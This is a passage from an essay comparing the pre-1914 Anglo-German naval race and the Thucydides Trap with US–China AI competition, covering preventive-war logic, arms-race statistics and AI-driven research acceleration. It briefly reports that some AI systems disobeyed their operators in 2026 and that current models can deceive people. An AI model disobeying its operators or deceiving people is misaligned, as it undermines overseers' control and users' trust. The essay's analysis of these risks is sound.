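The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which summarises Allison's research, lists 16 rivalries between a rising and a ruling power over the past 500 years. Twelve ended in war. The exceptions are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Germany's rise in Europe since the 1990s.

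Allison classifies Britain, supported by France and Russia, as the ruling power before 1914 and Germany as the rising one. They competed for land power in Europe and sea power worldwide, and the outcome was the First World War. Between 1860 and 1913, Germany's share of world manufacturing rose from 4.8% to 14.8%, while Britain's fell from 19.9% to 13.6%. As evidence of British fear, Allison's project quotes Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, who was convinced in 1902 that Germany was building its fleet for a war with Britain. His remark also supports Seligmann's view that the Admiralty worried about Germany well before 1906.

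The project also describes a second trap, in which Germany was the established power and Russia the rising one. It argues that the two rivalries together were the main reason a conflict between Austria-Hungary and Serbia became a general war.

### Crowe's memorandum

Allison compares Thucydides with Eyre Crowe, a British Foreign Office official born and educated in Germany, according to Classics of Strategy. Crowe's *Memorandum on the present state of British Relations with France and Germany* (1907) offered two explanations of German policy. Germany might be deliberately seeking to dominate Europe and the seas, or it might only want more trade, influence and prestige, with no clear long-term plan.

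Crowe thought Britain did not have to decide whether Germany was planning to become dominant or drifting into dominance. Drift could turn into a deliberate plan at any time, and even if it never did, the resulting dominance would be just as dangerous. German denials might be honest, he wrote, but "this is not a matter in which England can safely run any risks".

Eyre Crowe accepted Germany's right to expand its trade and to build whatever fleet it wanted, and he thought a weak Germany would leave France and Russia too strong. He did not conclude that Britain should hold Germany back, but he opposed further concessions without something in return, which he compared to paying a blackmailer. He also thought Germany would lose heart if Britain laid down two ships for every German one. Churchill threatened something similar in 1912.

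Grey called the memorandum "most valuable". Thomas Sanderson, the retired head of the Foreign Office, sent him a rebuttal, arguing that a country that sees every change as a threat is hardly less at fault than one that sees every change as an opportunity.

Sanderson had found a real weakness in Crowe's argument. If power is dangerous whatever its owner intends, Germany had just as much reason to fear the Royal Navy, and Crowe admitted that supremacy at sea naturally caused jealousy and fear. His argument also left Germany no way to reassure Britain except by remaining weaker. By the same reasoning, an American official could call advanced Chinese AI dangerous whatever Beijing intends, and a Chinese official could say the same of American AI.

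### What the count can show

Twelve of the 16 cases ended in war, a rate of 75%, but that figure is less informative than it looks. Even if the cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 93%. In fact, researchers chose the cases, and some of them are related. The Habsburgs appear in three cases in a row, and Germany is the rising power in both world wars.

Critics dispute which cases belong on the list. Historians may overlook countries that rose without much trouble, because rivalries that ended in a great war are easier to remember. If the list had missed eight peaceful cases, including them would lower the share that ended in war to 50%. Allison's project has invited suggestions for more cases.

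The count also lacks a comparison group. To show that a rising power makes war more likely, one would need to know how often great powers fought when neither was gaining on the other. If they fought just as often, the count would not be evidence that the shift in power led to war.

Coding a case requires a measure of power, and different measures can give different results. By 1913 Germany had passed Britain in manufacturing and made twice as much steel, but at sea it was well behind and no longer catching up. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* describes an attempt to determine how changes in measured power affect leaders' perceptions, which is the harder and more important question.

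Britain's treatment of the United States is a useful check on the Thucydides Trap, because the ruling power and the period are the same as in the German case. American naval tonnage nearly tripled between 1900 and 1910. The First Lord of the Admiralty admitted in 1901 that the Americans could afford a larger navy than Britain's, and said he would never quarrel with them if he could avoid it. The Admiralty quietly left the United States out of the two-power standard. Britain gave way in disputes over Canada, Latin America and the future Panama Canal, because it had more dangerous rivals closer to home and could find no ally against the United States in the Americas. Geography and the other threats Britain faced therefore shaped its response at least as much as the rise of American power did.

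The most damaging objection to the British–German case is that Britain, the ruling power, did not start the war. The political scientist Joseph Nye, among others, pointed out that Germany's fear of Russia was an important cause. In 1913 Russia announced a programme that would give its army a three-to-one advantage over Germany's by 1917. New railways, built with French money, would let Russia mobilise in two weeks. Germany's war plan assumed Russia would need six weeks, leaving time to defeat France first. Many German leaders wanted to fight before Russia gained these advantages.

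Allison can reply that his project includes Germany's rivalry with Russia. That reply keeps the general idea of a trap but changes the lesson for the naval race. German fear of Russia helps explain why the war began. The rivalry between Germany and Britain better explains why Britain joined it, since a German victory over France would have put the strongest army in Europe just across the Channel.

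### How a closing window leads to war

A preventive war is one that a country starts because it expects to grow weaker relative to a rival. Its leaders believe that war now would go better than war later, and the rival cannot make a believable promise to hold back once it is stronger. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 that if the rival could make such a promise, the two countries could strike a bargain and avoid the losses of war.

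Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100 points, and each would lose 10 points by fighting. The declining country has a 60% chance of winning a war now but only a 30% chance in ten years. If it fights now, it gets 60 − 10, or 50 points, on average. In ten years the rising country could expect 70 − 10, or 60 points, from a war, so it would accept no less in negotiations, leaving the declining country with at most 40.

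The declining country and the rising one would both gain from a permanent split that gave 55 points to the declining country and 45 to the rising one. The rising country can expect only 30 from a war now, but in ten years it could get at least 60 by threatening to fight. Its promise to be content with 45 is therefore not credible, even if its present leaders mean it.

Leaving aside what each country enjoys in the meantime, preventive war pays when

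fall in the chance of winning × value of the stake > combined cost of war

In the example, 0.3 × 100 is 30, which is more than 20. If the declining country's chance fell only from 60% to 45%, the left side would be 15 and a peaceful bargain would be possible.

Germany's position in 1914 fits all three steps. It expected to lose its advantage over Russia, it thought it could still win, and Russia could not promise never to use its larger army. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is similar, since an American oil embargo had cut off fuel that Japan could not replace. Allison codes both Germany and Japan as rising powers, but the leaders of both attacked because they expected their countries to grow weaker.

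### Whose window is closing in AI?

Allison applied his idea to AI in *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, which he wrote for The National Interest in 2019 after working with an unnamed technology executive. He described a "Thucydidean rivalry" between a rapidly rising China and a dominant United States. He expected the United States to keep a narrow lead for five years, after which China would quickly pass it. His evidence included China's lead in mobile payments and facial recognition, its larger supply of data and its many computer science graduates.

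That forecast has not come true for frontier models, where the United States was still ahead in late 2026. Allison thought brainpower mattered more in AI than computing power, so he gave little weight to what became the main American advantage. His forecast was partly about applying AI, where China has done better. But if China is not overtaking the United States at the frontier, the competition there does not fit the simple picture of a rising challenger and an anxious leader.

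Prasad and Welch, writing when GPT-4 was the leading model, worried instead about the challenger's anxiety. They thought Xi might feel "temporal claustrophobia" if China drew level only briefly. They quote Mulder's examples of this pressure, including Japan in 1941 and some Chinese Nationalists who in 1937 preferred to fight Japan before it grew stronger.

Ferguson reached nearly the opposite conclusion in June 2026, that a large American lead could push China to act. Xi might reasonably suspect that the United States would strike before China had finished its military build-up, and Anthropic's Mythos gave him a new reason to fear a cyberattack. That risk would seem greater the longer China waited.

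Ferguson argued that Taiwan was the obvious target because of TSMC. Following the analyst Eyck Freymann, he suggested that Beijing could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenge Washington to resist, without having to invade. The United States had used up many of its munitions against Iran. He thought threats to destroy TSMC's factories would be hollow because American AI companies depend on them. He therefore doubted that Xi would wait for Taiwan's January 2028 election in the hope of gaining control politically.

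| Country under pressure | What it expects to lose | What it might gain by acting early |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Its military advantage over Russia | Victory before the Russian army grows |
| Japan, 1941 | Fuel and military strength | Oil and other resources in South-East Asia |
| China, according to Prasad and Welch | A brief equality with the United States in AI | Control of Taiwan while American deterrence is weaker |
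| China, according to Ferguson | Its security against an American cyberattack | Control of TSMC |

The two warnings about China are compatible because both concern an expected fall in its power. In the formula, China's present strength matters less than the strength it expects to lose. A large but steady American lead would give Beijing less reason to act than a smaller lead that was growing quickly. Chinese leaders would have even more reason to act early if they expected the lead to become permanent.

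In Ferguson's argument, the remedy does not match the danger. If Xi fears a cyberattack within months, control of TSMC would give him little protection, because American companies would keep the chips they already have and could continue to run Mythos on them. Taking control might even provoke the attack. A customs claim would give Beijing power over the island's trade, but it would not put Chinese managers in charge of TSMC or keep foreign parts and engineers coming.

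Beijing also has reasons to wait. Chinese companies are expanding their production of memory and chips, so American export controls may hurt China less in the 2030s than they do now. Japan had no such prospect in 1941. Japan also needed oil to run the fleet it already had, whereas a shortage of new AI chips leaves China's existing forces intact. Ferguson is right that Chinese leaders have reason to be afraid, but his timetable is much less certain.

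His policy advice does not depend on the timetable. He writes that the Soviet Union was unwilling to limit arms in the first Cold War until it had caught up. He thinks China has reason to negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable.

### Xi and Trump on the trap

Xi used the phrase at his meeting with Trump in Beijing on 14 May 2026. In *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that he asked whether the two countries could overcome the trap and create a new model for relations between major powers. It also reported his warning that mishandling Taiwan could lead to clashes and even conflict. The ministry's account does not mention AI.

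Trump took Xi's remark about the Thucydides Trap as a comment on American decline. He replied that the United States had been declining under Biden and was now "the hottest Nation anywhere in the world" (Farrow and Fishel, 2026, *Trump responds to Xi's 'Thucydides Trap' comment about America's decline*). He did not address whether a rising and a ruling power could avoid war.

Xi was more definite in Washington that September, saying, "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome." In *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, Wang (2026) considered this perhaps the most consequential sentence of the visit. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the state-run Beijing Review, Liang (2026) connected the summit to technology and asked whether the leading powers could compete without the competition ending in domination or permanent confrontation.

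Allison has had some direct influence on this language. According to Harvard Kennedy School, he visits China every quarter and has discussed with Xi and members of Xi's team how to escape the trap.

Critics think Xi gains from the phrase. A commentary from the Lowy Institute argues that his questions assign blame in advance, so that any escalation will look like America's fault. The Heritage Foundation's *Why China Weaponized the Thucydides Trap* objects that the idea treats a rising power as merely reacting to others and can make China look like a victim. This is a fair criticism of how governments can use the idea. An account that mentions only British fear leaves out Tirpitz's decision to build a fleet that would put pressure on Britain.

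### Nuclear weapons and uncertain forecasts

Nuclear weapons change the calculation more than any other difference from 1914. If a war would do more combined damage to the two countries than the whole stake is worth, no fall in the chance of winning can justify starting one. In the example, that happens once the combined damage passes 100 points.

This protection is weaker against limited moves. Beijing might be drawn to a customs claim over Taiwan because it could hope to avoid nuclear war. Allison also noted in 2019 that he could find no equivalent in AI of mutual assured destruction, the stalemate in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed. If AI threatened to make China's nuclear forces useless, as Katzke and Futerman fear, deterrence would weaken just when Beijing felt most exposed.

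Leaders also know far less about the future of AI than German generals knew about the Russian army. The generals could count soldiers and study railway timetables, but nobody can say with similar confidence what a six-month lead in AI will be worth in a war. If there is only an even chance that AI will reduce a country's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, the expected fall is 15 points, which is too small to justify war in the example. Waiting would also show which forecast was right, but a leader who feared a sudden and irreversible loss might not want to wait.

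### When a forecast of war makes war likelier

Some historians accuse Crowe of helping to create the hostility he predicted, and one German historian called him the "evil spirit of the Foreign Office". According to Allison's project, general fatalism about a coming European war made German leaders more aggressive.

An example shows how fatalism can do this. Suppose the declining country would keep 70 points if peace lasted. War now is worth 50, as before, and war later is worth 30 − 10, or 20. If *w* is the chance that war will come anyway, waiting is worth 70 − 50*w*, so the country should wait if *w* is below 40%. A leader who thinks the chance is 20% expects 60 points from waiting, and so waits. A leader who takes 12 wars in 16 cases to mean a 75% chance of war expects only 32.5 points from waiting, and so attacks.

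Allison did not intend that reading. The Belfer Center describes his purpose as preventing war, and points to the four cases in which statesmen avoided it. The Toda Peace Institute's *China–US Relations After Trump's Beijing Visit* instead calls the relationship a managed rivalry, in which each country constrains the other. Xi's claim that the trap can be overcome is safer than a claim that war is likely, whatever he hopes to gain by making it.

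American officials sometimes talk about AI in more fatalistic terms. Ferguson quotes Bessent as saying that if the United States does not win in AI, "then it's game over". A Chinese leader who believed the same about his own country, and expected to lose, would have little reason to wait.

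## Britain won the race and war still came

By early 1912 Britain had a comfortable lead in finished capital ships, and Germany was about to put more of its money into the army. Over the next two years they got on better than they had for some time. In August 1914 they went to war anyway, over a crisis that began in the Balkans and had little to do with battleships.

### Ship totals in 1912 and 1914

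A ship-by-ship list in Hansard (1912) gives Britain 11 completed dreadnought battleships and four battlecruisers at the end of February 1912. Germany had seven battleships and two battlecruisers. The list dates the German ships from the start of their official trials and the British ones from completion, so if anything it favours Germany.

Totals for 1914 vary depending on which ships are counted. Corbett's *Naval Operations* (1920), the British official history, counts ships in commission in home waters just before the war. *Rise of the Dreadnought Battleship, 1906 to 1914* adds ships that were overseas or nearly complete. Bönker's figures in 1914-1918-online include all ships under construction.

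| Date | Ships included | Britain | Germany | British ships per German ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1912 | Finished battleships and battlecruisers | 15 | 9 | 1.7 |
| July 1914 | Battleships in commission in home waters | 20 | 13 | 1.5 |
| July 1914 | Battlecruisers in home waters | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| August 1914 | Both types, finished or nearly finished | 34 | 24 | 1.4 |
| August 1914 | Both types, in service or under construction | 45 | 26 | 1.7 |

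All the battleships in the table are dreadnoughts. The 34 British ships include two that British yards were building for Turkey and that Britain seized when war broke out. The 24 German ships include two battlecruisers that Germany did not finish until 1915 and 1917. Counting them makes the British lead look smaller than it was.

In July, Germany had 13 battleships to Britain's 20, almost exactly the two-to-three ratio that Tirpitz had planned, but this did not make Britain give way.

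Much of Britain's lead in 1914 resulted from the mistaken forecast of 1909. Hansard's list shows that Britain ordered the four extra ships in January 1910. They were the battleships *Conqueror*, *Monarch* and *Thunderer* and the battlecruiser *Princess Royal*. Without them, by Corbett's count, Britain would have had 17 battleships to Germany's 13 and each country would have had three battlecruisers, cutting Britain's combined lead from eight ships to four. Britain might have ordered other ships later, but its admirals' error probably left it safer when war came.

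Britain was also ahead in pre-dreadnoughts, with 38 to Germany's 22, not counting eight small German coast-defence ships. But it was weaker in destroyers. The Grand Fleet, Britain's main battle fleet, had 76, many of them slow, while Germany had 96 fast ones in home waters. German battleships had thicker armour, though the newest British ones had bigger guns.

### Germany turns back to the army

After its four-ship years ended in 1911, Germany slowed to two or three new capital ships a year, the rate Churchill assumed in his naval holiday offers. In February 1913 Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that he could accept a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones.

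Money was a large part of the reason. The German government depended heavily on tariffs and taxes on goods, and in 1909 the Reichstag rejected an inheritance tax that would have helped pay for the fleet.

The army also had a stronger claim on the money, because Russia was rearming. In 1913 the Reichstag voted to add about 130,000 men to the army. It paid for them partly with a one-time wealth tax that raised about a billion marks, more than twice the navy's annual budget.

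### From Kiel to Belgium

With the naval race less urgent, Britain and Germany found it easier to work together. During the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, Grey chaired a conference of ambassadors in London, where the two governments helped keep Austria-Hungary and Russia from fighting each other. In June 1914, British warships paid a friendly visit to the German fleet at Kiel. They were still there on 28 June, when a Bosnian Serb in Sarajevo killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne.

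Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary, which declared war on Serbia a month later. Russia mobilised to help Serbia. Germany's only war plan began with an attack on Russia's ally France through Belgium, so a war in the east also meant a war in the west. German troops entered Belgium on 4 August. Britain had guaranteed Belgian neutrality in an 1839 treaty, and declared war on Germany that night.

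The Royal Navy was unusually well prepared. It had called up its reserves for a practice mobilisation in July, and on the 29th about 150 ships left Portland for their war stations. According to *A Popular History of The Great War*, the fleet could have been this ready for at most about four weeks in an average year.

None of this deterred Germany, which hoped to defeat France in about six weeks. Battleships could not stop an army from crossing Belgium, and a blockade would take much longer than six weeks to hurt Germany. Britain could send only a small army to France at first. Bethmann did try to keep Britain out of the war, offering on 29 July to take no French territory in Europe if it stayed neutral, but Grey refused.

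### Did the race cause the war?

Britain's victory in the naval race clearly did not prevent war. It is harder to show that the race caused the war. According to Bönker, the race contributed only indirectly, because losing it spread panic in Germany. The view that the race led directly to the war became common during the war itself, in Britain and Germany and among foreign observers, especially Americans.

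The race's effect on Britain's choice is easier to trace. To keep enough ships facing Germany, Britain reduced its fleet in the Mediterranean. In the autumn of 1912 France moved its last battleships from Brest to the Mediterranean, leaving its northern coast largely to British protection. That November, Grey wrote to the French ambassador that this arrangement did not oblige either country to fight, but that if one of them expected an unprovoked attack, the two governments would discuss whether to act together.

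In August 1914 the German fleet could therefore have attacked a coast that France had left exposed partly because it trusted Britain. On 2 August, two days before the invasion of Belgium, the British cabinet promised to stop any such attack. Grey's letter had left Britain legally free, but many ministers felt honour required them to help.

Even so, the cabinet was divided until Germany threatened Belgium, and a German victory over France would have alarmed Britain with or without a naval race. The race probably made Britain quicker and more united in joining the war. It does little to explain why Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia or why Russia mobilised.

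### What Britain got for its battleships

Winning the race still helped Britain once the war had begun. The Grand Fleet was stationed in Scottish waters, where it could close the northern exit from the North Sea, while smaller ships closed the Channel. Corbett reports that German ocean trade stopped almost at once, and he credits the ships guarding these exits rather than the cruisers hunting German vessels around the world. Britain could also send troops and supplies to France and receive them from the rest of the empire.

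The Germans had expected the British fleet to seek battle near the German coast, where mines and torpedo boats could wear it down. But Germany's route to the oceans ran past Britain, so the British could wait. The two battle fleets met in full strength only once, at Jutland in 1916, and the blockade continued afterwards.

By the winter of 1916–17 many Germans in the cities were going hungry, partly because of the British blockade and partly because of a failed potato harvest and poor distribution. The blockade did not win the war alone, and historians disagree about how much it contributed. But a British defeat at sea could have cut off Britain's food supply and its army in France.

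This advantage depended on harbours as well as ships, and Britain had neglected its harbours. It chose Rosyth, in Scotland, as a main base in 1903 but did not expect to finish it before the end of 1915. By then the fleet had outgrown the original plan. The Grand Fleet first used Scapa Flow, an anchorage in the Orkney Islands that had almost no defences when the war began.

Submarines exposed that weakness. They appeared in the north on 9 August 1914, five days after Britain entered the war, and the Grand Fleet withdrew from the North Sea, according to a British Naval Staff history. That October a German mine sank the new dreadnought *Audacious*. Germany had begun the war with fewer than 30 submarines, because Tirpitz had spent most of the navy's money on battleships.

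Submarines later became Germany's main threat to Britain. In April 1917, after Germany allowed them to sink merchant ships without warning, the Allies and neutral countries lost more than 800,000 tons of shipping. Losses fell after Britain began organising merchant ships into escorted convoys. The attacks also helped bring the United States into the war. British battleships could do little against the submarines, and neither Germany's submarines nor its battle fleet could break the British blockade.

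### Arms races and war in the statistics

The dreadnought race alone cannot show whether arms races usually make war more likely. In 1979 Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre later applied to AI, compared 99 serious disputes between major powers. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes that occurred during an arms race, and in only three of the other 71.

Paul Diehl, another political scientist, repeated the test in 1983 with different rules and found little difference. The table compares their results with later work.

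| Study | Disputes during an arms race that led to war | Other disputes that led to war |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample, 1997, using Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer data on strategic rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Wallace's result depended heavily on the two world wars. He split each into many pairs of countries and counted every pair as a separate war, so a few very large wars supplied most of his 23 cases. He included the Soviet Union's attack on Japan in 1945, although both countries had armed to fight other enemies.

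His measure of an arms race was also open to criticism. It multiplied the two countries' rates of growth in military spending, so a build-up by one country could look like a race. If one country's spending grew by 30% a year and the other's by 4%, the product would be 120, higher than the 100 produced if both grew by 10%. Diehl instead counted a build-up as a race only if both countries had increased spending by at least 8% a year over three years.

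Diehl's result also had a weakness, because only 12 of his disputes came during an arms race. Three of those led to war, and if one had not, the rate would have fallen from 25% to 17%, close to the 14% for other disputes.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes. She found a link between arms races and war every time, even after removing the pairs of opponents from the world wars. In the version shown in the table, 31 of 257 disputes led to war. Of the 53 disputes that took place during an arms race, 14 led to war, when about six would have if arms races made no difference. Chance alone would produce such a large difference about three times in 10,000. That calculation treats every dispute as independent, though many involved the same rivals.

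Sample also noticed that many arms races Wallace and Diehl had recorded as ending peacefully were between countries that fought within five years. The Agadir crisis of 1911 shows how this can happen. Britain and Germany were in an arms race and the crisis passed without war, but they were fighting three years later.

The newer data follow an approach that Douglas Gibler and colleagues set out in 2005, which covers only confrontations between countries that already regarded each other as rivals. The coding is still provisional, but the result is close to Sample's. Together, the later studies suggest that disputes during an arms race are about three times as likely to lead to war as other disputes, though most of them still end without war.

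That does not prove the weapons cause the wars. Governments arm faster when they expect to fight, and a quarrel over territory can produce both an arms race and a war. The effects of a build-up might also change over time, and Benmelech and Monteiro examine the idea that military spending raises tension at first but reduces conflict in the long run. None of the figures in the table separate races with a clear winner from close ones, so they cannot be used to judge whether winning would make the leader safer.

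### What it would mean to win an AI race

Prasad and Welch class both the naval race and AI as indefinite races, which have no finish line. They illustrate this with a joke about two hikers and a bear, in which one hiker puts on running shoes because he only has to outrun his friend. Winning such a race means being ahead when the danger arrives. Britain and Germany had to fight with the ships they had in August 1914, and neither had known in advance when war would come.

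Prasad and Welch make another argument in the same article that makes AI look more like a definite race. They warn that if China were first to develop AI that transformed its economy, the gap in national income could grow exponentially. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first is almost twice as large after ten years. If the second then copies the technology and also grows by 10%, the first stays almost twice as large. An early lead could therefore have lasting effects even if the race continued.

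Transformer reports that the Biden administration restricted chip exports partly because of a stronger version of this idea, the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. That would be a definite race, but only if AI gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line but describes what success would look like. It wants the United States to have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would mean that China did not match that year's best American models until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic treats model quality as the most important of four areas of competition. The others are how widely a country uses AI at home, how much of the world uses its technology, and whether its politics stay stable through the economic changes AI brings. Anthropic accepts that China could come out ahead with slightly weaker models by adopting them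 faster.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is unconvinced. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he likens Anthropic's policy papers to religious dogma and accuses the company of ignoring contrary evidence. In his research, he stresses how well countries put general-purpose technologies to use, a reason to doubt that having the best model decides the contest.

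#### From a better model to national power

Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. He calls Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead an incomplete chain of reasoning. A drone needs minerals, factories, trained operators and supply lines as well as software. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China uses AI in more factories and hospitals.

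Bauschard would judge a lead by what it lets one country do to another. The ability to break into American weapons systems would be serious if the United States could not detect the attacks or recover from them. A higher leaderboard rank might not matter if the advantage worked only on tests, could not be used at scale or disappeared with the next release.

A lead in an arms race can be many steps removed from its effects, as Britain's was. Having more battleships let Britain control the exits from the North Sea. Germany's ships had to use those exits to reach the Atlantic, so Britain could impose a blockade, which took years to weaken Germany. If Germany had had an open Atlantic coast, the same 20 battleships would have achieved much less.

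Supporters of an American lead can offer a more direct mechanism. Amodei told ChinaTalk that very powerful AI would be like adding a country of ten million people, each as able as a Nobel Prize winner in every field. Such a workforce could design the drones and improve the factories that Bauschard lists, although building them would still take time.

On this view, the number of AI workers matters as well as their quality. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage over China is its roughly ninefold lead in compute, not its lead of a few months in research. If both countries' models were equally good and efficient, the United States could run nine times as many AI workers as China in its laboratories, economy and, if necessary, armed forces.

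Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If five American companies equally divided the country's nine-to-one advantage in compute, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project. The national advantage would then matter more for the whole economy than for a race to build one model.

The measure of who is ahead could also be wrong. In a note on Prasad and Welch's article, ChinaTalk's editor, Jordan Schneider, points out that navies spent too little on submarines before the First World War, and that the importance of aircraft carriers surprised many people in the Second. A country could lead in the largest AI models and still be vulnerable to something cheaper that nobody was counting.

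#### Using a temporary lead

Even a temporary lead can be useful if it gives researchers time to work on safety. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn more from an extra year now than they could have in 2023.

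Using the time means giving up some of the lead. A company that is 18 months ahead and spends 12 of them on testing has six left if its rival keeps going. Anthropic hopes that the American lead will provide both breathing room and leverage over Beijing, but a month used for one can't also be used for the other. The conflict would be smaller if China slowed down too, or if Parrack is right that pacing development would slow the United States only a little overall.

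Britain could risk its cuts of 1906 to 1908 because it had enough shipyards to recover when Germany built faster. An AI company that slowed down would need to be just as sure that it could speed up again, and it would need reliable information about its rival.

The naval record only modestly supports the hope that a lead brings bargaining power. Britain had a large lead in February 1912, but Haldane still failed to get an agreement in Berlin. Tirpitz accepted a lower ratio a year later mainly because the army needed the money.

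## Where AI differs from battleships

Unlike a battleship, which could blockade a port, AI systems can already help run factories and design better AI systems. In 2026, some AI systems also disobeyed their operators, which a battleship could not do. These differences weaken several lessons of the naval race, including those about the value of a lead and whether rivals can agree to slow down.

### Invention and adoption

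In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Michael Horowitz argued that AI is less like a weapon than like electricity or the internal combustion engine. Economists call these general-purpose technologies because people use them in almost every industry.

The country that invents a technology may not gain the most from it. Horowitz's example is the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. The British were the best at fighting with battleships, and at first they wanted carriers mainly to launch planes that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies used the carrier as a floating airfield, which transformed naval warfare. Horowitz warns that the United States could likewise invent AI and fall behind in using it, because officers find it hard to argue for change in a military that believes it is already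 ahead.

Dreadnoughts were easier to adopt than AI. They did the same job as the ships they replaced, so a navy that could afford one already had most of the officers, bases and tactics it needed. A count of ships was therefore a fair measure of naval strength. A count of chips or a ranking of models is a weaker measure of national power, since two countries with the same AI could use it very differently.

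Horowitz expected military AI to spread quickly and narrow the gap between the United States and China if companies kept developing it mainly for civilian customers. Leading countries would keep more of their advantage if the important uses came from defence research, or if only the richest countries could afford the computing power.

Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, doubt that general-purpose technologies make countries more equal in military power. They argue that such a technology affects armed forces slowly, through many small uses and higher industrial output. A military needs engineers, suppliers and infrastructure from the civilian economy to use it, so countries with strong civilian industries gain an advantage.

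Their main evidence is the history of electricity. In 1911 an American magazine predicted that by 1950 armies would blow up ammunition stores from afar with invisible currents. The uses that mattered were less dramatic, such as telephones, searchlights and radio. Electricity was also essential to the dreadnought, because electrical range finders and communications let officers direct all the heavy guns from one place.

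Ding and Dafoe compare Britain, which had a strong electrical industry, with Russia, which did not. Russia's army subsidised electrical firms and trained its own scientists, but still went to war in 1914 short of equipment and skilled operators. One of the two Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg had only 25 telephones. The Germans intercepted its marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain the gap without any special role for electricity. To check this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which needed far fewer specialists. Russia did better with submarines. British submarines sank 15 merchant ships in the Baltic, and one class of Russian submarines sank eight in 1916 and 1917. The comparison supports their argument, though it covers only two countries and two technologies.

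It is less clear which country Ding and Dafoe's theory favours today. The United States has more compute and stronger AI companies, while China has more factories in which to use AI. Ding and Dafoe think a wide base of AI engineers matters more than a few star researchers, so a lead of several months in the best model would not be enough to determine which country the theory favours.

They also suggested that if AI followed the same timetable as electricity, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That now looks too slow, since American forces used a commercial model in operations against Iran in 2026. But reorganising a military around a technology takes longer than buying it. The US Navy took 15 years to adopt radio fully, partly because senior officers feared losing authority over their own ships. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju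 and colleagues, 2026), reports that security experts interviewed for it often named adoption as the decisive factor. One of them, former navy secretary Richard Danzig, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

Because AI has many uses, a pause would also mean giving up more than a pause in building battleships. Churchill's naval holiday would have saved Britain £12 million, and few people outside the shipyards and arms firms would have missed the ships. A pause in AI could delay new medicines and economic growth as well as weapons. Both governments would therefore need a stronger reason to stop than Britain and Germany did.

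### AI that helps to build better AI

AI can speed up work on its own successors. British designers learned from each dreadnought, but having more dreadnoughts did not help them design the next one faster. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which better AI adds to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds still better AI. They call this an intelligence explosion if the loop is strong enough to compress years of progress into months. It could happen through software alone, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas new chip factories take years to build.

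Much of the research process is already automated. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These company figures measure how much work AI does, which may not match how much it speeds up the company's progress. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

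#### When the loop would sustain itself

New ideas get harder to find, so the loop could still fade out. To judge whether it would, researchers use a number *r*, the percentage growth in software efficiency that each 1% of growth in research effort can sustain. Suppose *r* is 1.5 and research effort grows by 10% a year, so efficiency grows by 15% a year. If AI did all the research, this 15% gain would let the same chips do about 15% more research. That is more than the 10% needed to sustain the pace, so progress would speed up. If *r* were 0.8, efficiency would grow by only 8% and progress would slow down.

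Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The data are limited, and both conditions would be hard to meet.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that the loop would sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9%. Progress therefore still depends on adding people and chips, though the gain has been rising. The higher estimates of *r* are consistent with this because they describe what would happen once AI did all the research.

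#### Limits on chips and experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. The limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, but it might if small experiments are a good guide to large models. Chan and colleagues say the data cannot yet settle this. Training runs also limit the pace of progress, since they can take three months or more however capable the researchers are.

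Better judgement could partly make up for scarce chips, because a researcher who chooses experiments well can run fewer. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on this skill. It finds that improving judgement gives AI a second way to speed up research, besides doing more work per chip. But each of its tasks ran on one H100 and gave quick, clear results, whereas frontier experiments are much larger and harder to interpret.

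These limits strengthen Parrack's case that America's main advantage over China is its compute, because a country with more chips can run more experiments.

#### From a small lead to a decisive one

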